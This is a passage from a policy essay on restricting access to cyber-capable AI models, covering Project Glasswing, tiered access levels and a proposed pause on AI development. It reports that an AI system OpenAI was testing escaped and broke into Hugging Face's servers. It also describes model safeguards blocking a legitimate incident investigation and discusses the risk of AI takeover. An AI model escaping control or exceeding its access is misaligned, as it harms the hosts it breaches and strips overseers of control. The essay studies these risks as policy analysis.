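Anthropic began the largest trial of this strategy in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 organisations that maintain important software also received access, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reports that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

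The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of partners. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had added another 5,500 verified flaws by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater, because the survey covered only some partners.

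Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports an analysis of Glasswing's open-source findings by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November Anthropic reported 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them publicly. Removing duplicates and withdrawn reports left 5,276, of which the list showed only 217 (about 4%) as fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calculates that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

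Garrity calls this a "staggering failure", but the public list leaves out much of the benefit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without appearing on it. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox. Garrity also counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number listed as fixed.

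There are too few people to check possible flaws, though. By 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It now lets maintainers request free scans and check the results themselves, which gives more work to people who were already short of time. By early November the lead maintainer of curl had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

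More than a fifth of the findings on the public list were duplicates. Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw. If that explains most of the duplicates, attackers could be finding these flaws too, and defenders lose much of their head start when repairs are slow.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In October the company started a programme that provides on-site engineers as well as AI models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Funding engineers should cause much less spillover than training another model, and engineers can help install fixes after the flaws have been listed.

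### Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

Most defenders are outside Glasswing, and restrictions can hinder them. In July 2026 an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log of more than 17,000 events contained attack commands. The team used a Chinese open-weight model instead and finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

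Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and has a commercial interest in easier access. But Ondrejka accepts the case for safeguards, because the skill that helps a security team reconstruct an attack can help someone carry one out. Checking users' identities doesn't remove that danger, since intruders steal passwords and employees can misuse their access.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes an attempt to separate these users. The generally available models block most cybersecurity work, while approved teams can apply for one of three levels of access. The Hacker News gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark:

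| Access | Intended work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any ordinary use | All 50 tasks blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, malware and software flaws | 46 tasks blocked |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised test attacks | No tasks blocked, 34 completed |

The model also completed 34 tasks with no safeguards, so the safeguards on Red Team Access did not reduce its success. A third level, with the fewest safeguards, is for a small number of organisations, including the Glasswing partners. These results show that a developer can offer the same model with very different limits. The benchmark results don't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work, which Hugging Face's team would also want to know.

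The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks restriction is the wrong strategy altogether. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues as follows:

1. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Attackers can remove their safeguards and train them further for attacks.
2. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the companies that run them watch for misuse.
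3. Restricting closed models therefore takes little from attackers but a lot from defenders.
4. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it, so wide access should help them more.

Saxe would make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, so that the world doesn't come to depend on Chinese ones. He accepts that this would help some attackers.

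The argument is persuasive for closed models with good monitoring, since attackers who use them risk exposure. It is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw one after release. A lead of a few months can also be valuable to an organisation that acts quickly, such as Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws in one month. A hospital that takes nine months to install a fix gets much less from the same lead, because attackers may have an equivalent model before the hospital finishes.

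Saxe observed in July that AI had not caused the crisis that supporters of restriction seemed to expect. But at that time, few attackers could use a model that was as good as Mythos and lacked safeguards.

Small organisations could lose under either policy. Restricted access may exclude a rural hospital while attackers catch up, and open access may give it a powerful tool that none of its staff has time to run. The 2025 scheme suggests that a government could keep a very capable model tightly controlled and use it to test other organisations' defences, so a hospital could learn its weaknesses without running the model. The hospital would still need someone to fix them. Saxe's list of common weaknesses includes administrators' login pages open to the internet, old software and missing second login checks, all of which people can fix without a frontier model.

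### The developer keeps its access

Differential access limits misuse by outsiders, but it does not stop a developer from using its own model to speed up AI research. Project Glasswing did not require Anthropic to keep Mythos away from its training code. A developer that shares a model with few others may even widen its lead, because its researchers can use the model when most rivals can't.

Limiting who may use a model also leaves the other channels open. Any transfer between skills has already happened by the time the limit is set, and the developer's researchers still know how they trained the model. Once their free credits run out, Glasswing partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos, and Anthropic can spend that money on further training. By announcing the project, Anthropic also told its rivals what an AI model could now do.

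A company could promise not to use a defensive model in its own AI research, and outside evaluators with access to its internal records could check whether it kept the promise. This would close the most direct route from the finished model to faster research. But engineers could still apply what they learned from building it to the next model, so the company would also have to decide which methods they may reuse.

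### Speeding up defence or slowing the danger

Slowing AI research directly would counter this kind of spillover whichever channel it came through. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes three factors in developing AI safely: progress on safety, the ability to judge risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Restraint depends on judging risks, because a company that cannot tell when its models are becoming dangerous won't know when to hold back.

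Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include slowing risky developments in a good overall strategy but consider it less promising than speeding up protective applications, for two main reasons. First, acceleration is more cooperative, because almost everyone can support a useful application, whereas delay has real downsides and many people are earnestly trying to advance the technology. Second, acceleration is easier, because one group can build something without anyone's permission, whereas if some investors abandon a profitable technology, others may replace them.

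Spillover weakens both reasons. People who fear automated AI research have grounds to oppose a bug finder that speeds it up. And a single group that can build a defence without permission can also cause the spillover without permission.

The model of the defenders' lead shows how the two strategies fit together. If people also delay the danger by *b* months, and this delays the defence by *d* months, the lead becomes:

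new lead = old lead + *a*(1 − *s*) + *b* − *d*

In the hospital example, the six-month investment with a spillover ratio of 0.5 raised the lead to six months but brought the danger forward by three months. A three-month slowdown that did not delay the defence would cancel that loss and raise the lead to nine months, the same as with no spillover.

The hard part is keeping *d* small. A ban on stronger general models could delay a better bug finder by as much as it delays the danger, but it would cause much less delay for hospitals installing fixes that already exist.

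### Christiano's case for a pause

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and defended it in 2023, now wants companies to stop improving the methods they use to build the most advanced AI. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself in the interview that Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published on 16 November. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are automating more and more of AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research they can do.
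2. Without a slowdown, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.
3. At some point during such rapid progress, people would probably lose the ability to control the systems they were building.
4. Slowing down at that point would be costly, because companies' security is too weak. Another country, such as China, might steal the weights or the training methods and continue.
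5. Companies should therefore pause progress on methods until they can protect both.

Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed. In Patel's summary, the pause should last until companies have secured their weights and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says it should last until both security and alignment are ready, which could make it years longer. Companies already know many ways to improve security, but Christiano thinks no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

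The pause would prevent companies from turning gains from defensive training into better methods for building AI, which is the main danger that differential access does not address. Companies would also have an urgent use for their defensive tools. They could use their bug finders and theorem provers to secure the computers that hold their model weights, without using them to design the next model.

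A pause could backfire if it left out important parts of AI progress. *We're not ready*, an essay that predates Christiano's proposal, warns that if a ban on large training runs let better methods and more hardware accumulate, progress after the ban might be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense. Christiano's pause covers methods, but companies could still buy chips. If the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing), doubling the computing for experiments during the pause would let the same researchers make discoveries about 41% faster afterwards (√2 ≈ 1.41). Limiting chips or restarting gradually would reduce this rebound.

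The other main objection concerns countries that don't pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to go ahead, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

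About 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

A pause too short to solve alignment could still be useful if defenders prepared for it. A nine-month pause would give the hospitals enough time to test and install one complete round of repairs while the best attack tools barely improved.
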